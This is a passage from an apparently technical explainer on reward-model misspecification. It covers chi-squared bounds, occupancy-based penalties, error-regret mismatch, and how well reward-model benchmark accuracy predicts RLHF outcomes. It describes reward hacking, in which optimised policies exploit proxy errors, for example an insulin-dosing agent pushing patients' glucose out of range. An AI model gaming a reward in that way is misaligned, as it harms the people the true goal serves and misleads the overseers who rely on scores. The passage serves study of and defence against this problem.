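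The proof shows where the divergence comes from. Standardise both rewards and let D be the proxy minus *r* times the goal, which is the part of the proxy that the goal does not predict. Under the base policy, D has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − *r*². Under the new policy its mean is G_U − *r*G_V, which equals the sum of D × (μ − μ₀) over all states and actions. Dividing one factor by √μ₀ and multiplying the other by it changes nothing, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives:

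G_U − *r*G_V ≤ √(Σ μ₀D²) × √(Σ (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀) = √(1 − *r*²) × √χ²

Rearranging this gives the bound. The correlation limits squared errors only after they are weighted by μ₀, so an action with frequency *w* could have an error as large as √((1 − *r*²)/*w*). Dividing by μ₀ in the divergence allows for errors of that size on rare actions.

To put numbers into the bound, suppose a program picks at random from the top share *q* of the base policy's answers by proxy score. The divergence is then 1/*q* − 1. If the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the results are:

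| Correlation | Answers kept | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if both are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Top half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | Top 1% | 99 | 2.67 | −1.86 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | Top half | 1 | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | Top 1% | 99 | 2.67 | −11.90 | 1.33 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the bound guarantees an improvement down to about the top 4%. Under stricter selection a loss is possible, but in the well-behaved case the goal keeps rising, so a negative bound does not predict harm.

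The actual outcome is sometimes close to the worst case. When the person who rests on 99% of tired days switches to always walking, the divergence is 74 and the proxy rises by 0.70 standard deviations. The true reward falls by 0.699, and the largest fall possible under the bound is 0.704.

The proxy gain can never exceed √χ², so the guaranteed gain is at most 0.63√χ² for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.27√χ² for 0.5. For the same χ², a worse proxy therefore has a smaller maximum guarantee, even though the formula divides by *r*. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct a case where some policy improves both proxy and goal, yet the bound is not above zero for any policy. Someone who maximises the bound would then have no reason to leave the base policy.

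The bound also requires the true correlation, which a sample may not reveal. Suppose a proxy equals the goal except on one action, taken once in a million steps, where it is 100 standard deviations too high. The true correlation is 0.995, but a sample of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of missing that action, in which case the measured correlation is exactly 1. The penalty term is then zero, and the formula implies that every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the goal.

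### Penalties on actions and penalties on occupancy

The bound suggests maximising the proxy minus a multiple of √χ². This differs in two ways from the KL penalty that developers normally use.

The first difference between the χ² and KL penalties is how strongly they penalise rare behaviour. Choosing only from the top 1% of answers gives a χ² of 99 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. Moving 1% of the probability to a single one-in-a-million answer gives almost the same χ², 100, but a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. This is why the KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

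The second difference is that the usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state, while the bound compares how often the policies reach each state and action. Small changes in action probabilities can add up to large changes in how often the policies reach each state. In a construction by Laidlaw and colleagues, an agent in a good state has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad one, which the proxy prefers. With a discount factor of 0.99, raising this chance from 1% to 2% cuts the share of time spent in the good state from a half to a third, yet the KL divergence between the action probabilities is only 0.004 nats. As the discount factor approaches 1, the change in action probabilities can shrink towards zero and still produce as large a shift in time spent. Laidlaw and colleagues use this to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities, whatever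 its scale, can guarantee an improvement.

They compared the penalties in five environments. To estimate the divergence between occupancy measures, they trained a neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength. "Occupancy" here covers states and actions together.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood glucose (thousands) | Watering tomatoes | Chatbot |
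|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | Same as on actions |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | Same as on actions |
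| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | Not run |

The penalty on occupancy made the largest difference in the glucose task, where a program doses insulin for diabetes patients and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the action probabilities, but over time it takes patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. In the pandemic task, even the best penalty recovered little of what training on the true reward achieved. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, but they would differ for a language model that takes many steps, such as one that uses tools.

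These results depend on choosing each penalty's strength by the true reward it achieved, which someone with only a proxy cannot do. But the occupancy penalties did well over a wider range of strengths. The results also depend on what the penalty counts. In the traffic task, a χ² penalty on states alone reached only −2.18, worse than either penalty on actions.

### When a small error guarantees small regret

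The chi-squared bound covers policies that stay near the data. For full optimisation, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) examines when a small average error on the data guarantees small regret. The paper uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a learned reward has a small error but leads to large regret. Whether the guarantee holds depends on whether we fix the data or the error first.

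Suppose we fix the data. Let *e* be the average gap between proxy and goal per step in the data, and let *w* be the smallest weight that the data give to any step taken by the best policy for either one. The argument behind the earlier bound for single states then gives:

regret ≤ 2*e* / (*w*(1 − γ))

If the data cover every action in every state, then *w* is positive and a small enough error makes the regret as small as we like.

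Suppose we first set a limit on the average error, at any level above zero. We can then choose a bad policy and a data distribution that puts very little weight on the steps this policy takes. We define a proxy that gives a reward slightly above the highest true reward on those steps and equals the goal everywhere else. The average error stays below the limit because those steps have so little weight, but the bad policy is the best one under the proxy.

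In the walking example, suppose the proxy is right except that it gives 3 instead of −1 for walking when tired. In data from the person who rests on 99% of tired days, the average gap is 0.013. Optimising the proxy leads to always walking, which loses half the attainable value. If the person rests on 99.9% of tired days, the gap falls to 0.0013, but the loss stays the same.

As with single states, better weights can't always prevent this. If 1,000 bad policies have no steps in common, at least one of them has a weight of 0.001 or less in any data set. A proxy can then make this policy look best with an average error of only 0.001, as a share of the range of rewards. Language models have a similar problem because they can give a harmful answer in many different ways. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

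These worst cases assume that the optimiser finds the error. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that policy gradient training, the usual kind for language models, often won't find it, because an answer's influence on each update is proportional to its current probability. If the proxy is wrong only about answers that start out improbable enough, training on it gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward, up to a given time.

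The proof uses a simplified model with one prompt and exact updates, and the protection runs out quickly. If the vectors describing the answers have length at most 1, each extra unit of training time lowers the permitted starting probability by a factor of about 22,000. The result still helps explain why a brief training run can be safe with a proxy that would fail under full optimisation.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained model?

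Reward-model benchmarks, which mostly report accuracy, are the most common test on held-out data. Several studies have checked whether accuracy predicts how good a language model becomes when optimised against the reward model. Besides those already described, they include Shang and colleagues' study and *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Reward models | Correlation with result, best-of-*n* | Correlation with result, reinforcement learning |
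|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 113 for best-of-*n*, 17 for PPO | 0.87 | Rough signal for weak reward models only |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Not tested | −0.28 and −0.51 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13, on each of four language models | Not tested | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Not tested | 0.22 to 0.38 |

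(Wen and Shang and their colleagues give rank correlations, the others Pearson correlations.)

A reward model's accuracy predicts its best-of-*n* performance fairly well. *RewardBench 2* tested this with 113 reward models, each picking from 16 answers per prompt on seven sets of tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models ranged from poor to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The evidence that accuracy predicts reinforcement learning results is much weaker.

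The low correlations should also be interpreted cautiously, because one unusual reward model can produce them. Lai and colleagues studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of them had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.7% and 74.1% on one). A language model improved steadily when trained against one, but its performance collapsed when trained against the other, which more often gave unsound reasons for correct choices (59% of the time, compared with 40%).

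Lai and colleagues therefore propose a stricter score, which counts a choice only if the reasons also match a reference written by a stronger model. This score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained models. Without the reward model that caused the collapse, however, the correlation for plain accuracy on the first benchmark rises from 0.37 to 0.81, and that for the stricter score falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The stricter score still correlates better, but the difference is small over six models.

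The negative correlations that Razin and colleagues found have a similar explanation. One of their six reward models was perfectly accurate by design, but its scores varied too little for fast learning. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Variance is useful in practice because measuring it requires no human judgements, only answers from the language model and a common scale for the reward models. It can't replace accuracy, however. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise with the score.

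Other properties that mattered depend on the language model as well as the reward model:

- **Whose answers the test uses.** One of Razin and colleagues' reward models, trained on other models' answers, was right about 76% of such pairs but only 59% of pairs from the language model it had to train. Another, trained on that model's own answers, scored 63% and 66%. A standard benchmark would favour the first, though reward models of that type were poor teachers. Wen and colleagues, however, found that testing on the language model's own answers did not consistently improve predictions.
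- **A shared origin.** In *RewardBench 2*, reward models built from a different starting model than the language model often gave poor results with PPO, even if they were near the top of the benchmark. Training the reward model on different prompts also hurt.
- **Which errors the reward model makes.** Shang and colleagues show that some errors speed up learning. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and all others are worth −1. In their simplified model, training at first pushes the mediocre answer up 89 times as hard as the best one, and can then stall there for a long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids this.

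Shang and colleagues used the last point to adjust accuracy. Their version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers score below the language model's current average, because training is unlikely to favour them. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the results better, but the correlations were still below 0.4.

All of these studies use a stand-in for human judgement. Wen et al., Razin et al. and Shang et al. use another reward model, while Lai et al. and *RewardBench 2* use scores on standard tasks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which makes the same kind of comparison for individual users' preferences, uses a language model as judge. A reward model could share errors with the stand-in, and none of these experiments would reveal them.

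### Choosing between two proxies with held-out data

Held-out data can show that a proxy does badly on ordinary behaviour, which is a good reason to reject it if the data resemble the behaviour it will score. They are less useful for telling two decent proxies apart. On 1,000 comparisons, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so a half-point lead is weak evidence that one proxy is better.

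For best-of-*n*, the sample size gives a usable limit on the chance of a serious error, as it did for states that nobody has observed. If someone scores 10,000 independent answers by both proxy and goal and finds no serious error, they can be 95% confident that best-of-64 has at most about a 2% chance of drawing one among its 64 answers. The same check gives no useful limit for best-of-10,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because it changes the probability of each answer, so someone needs to check fresh answers from the partly trained model.

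A higher correlation on held-out data is not a reason to expect a better result from full optimisation. On data from the person who rests on 99% of tired days, the proxy that gives 1 for every walk has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, while the proxy that gives 1 for walking when rested and −100 for walking when tired has a correlation of 0.20. Yet fully optimising the first proxy loses half the attainable value, and fully optimising the second loses none.

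Walks when tired make up about one step in 300 in the data, and these steps show a difference between the two proxies. The first proxy gives them a reward of 1 when the true reward is −1, while the second only exaggerates a real penalty. An average over all steps hides this difference, so it helps to look separately at steps where a proxy's score is high and the true score is low. This check still requires the person to have walked when tired at least once.
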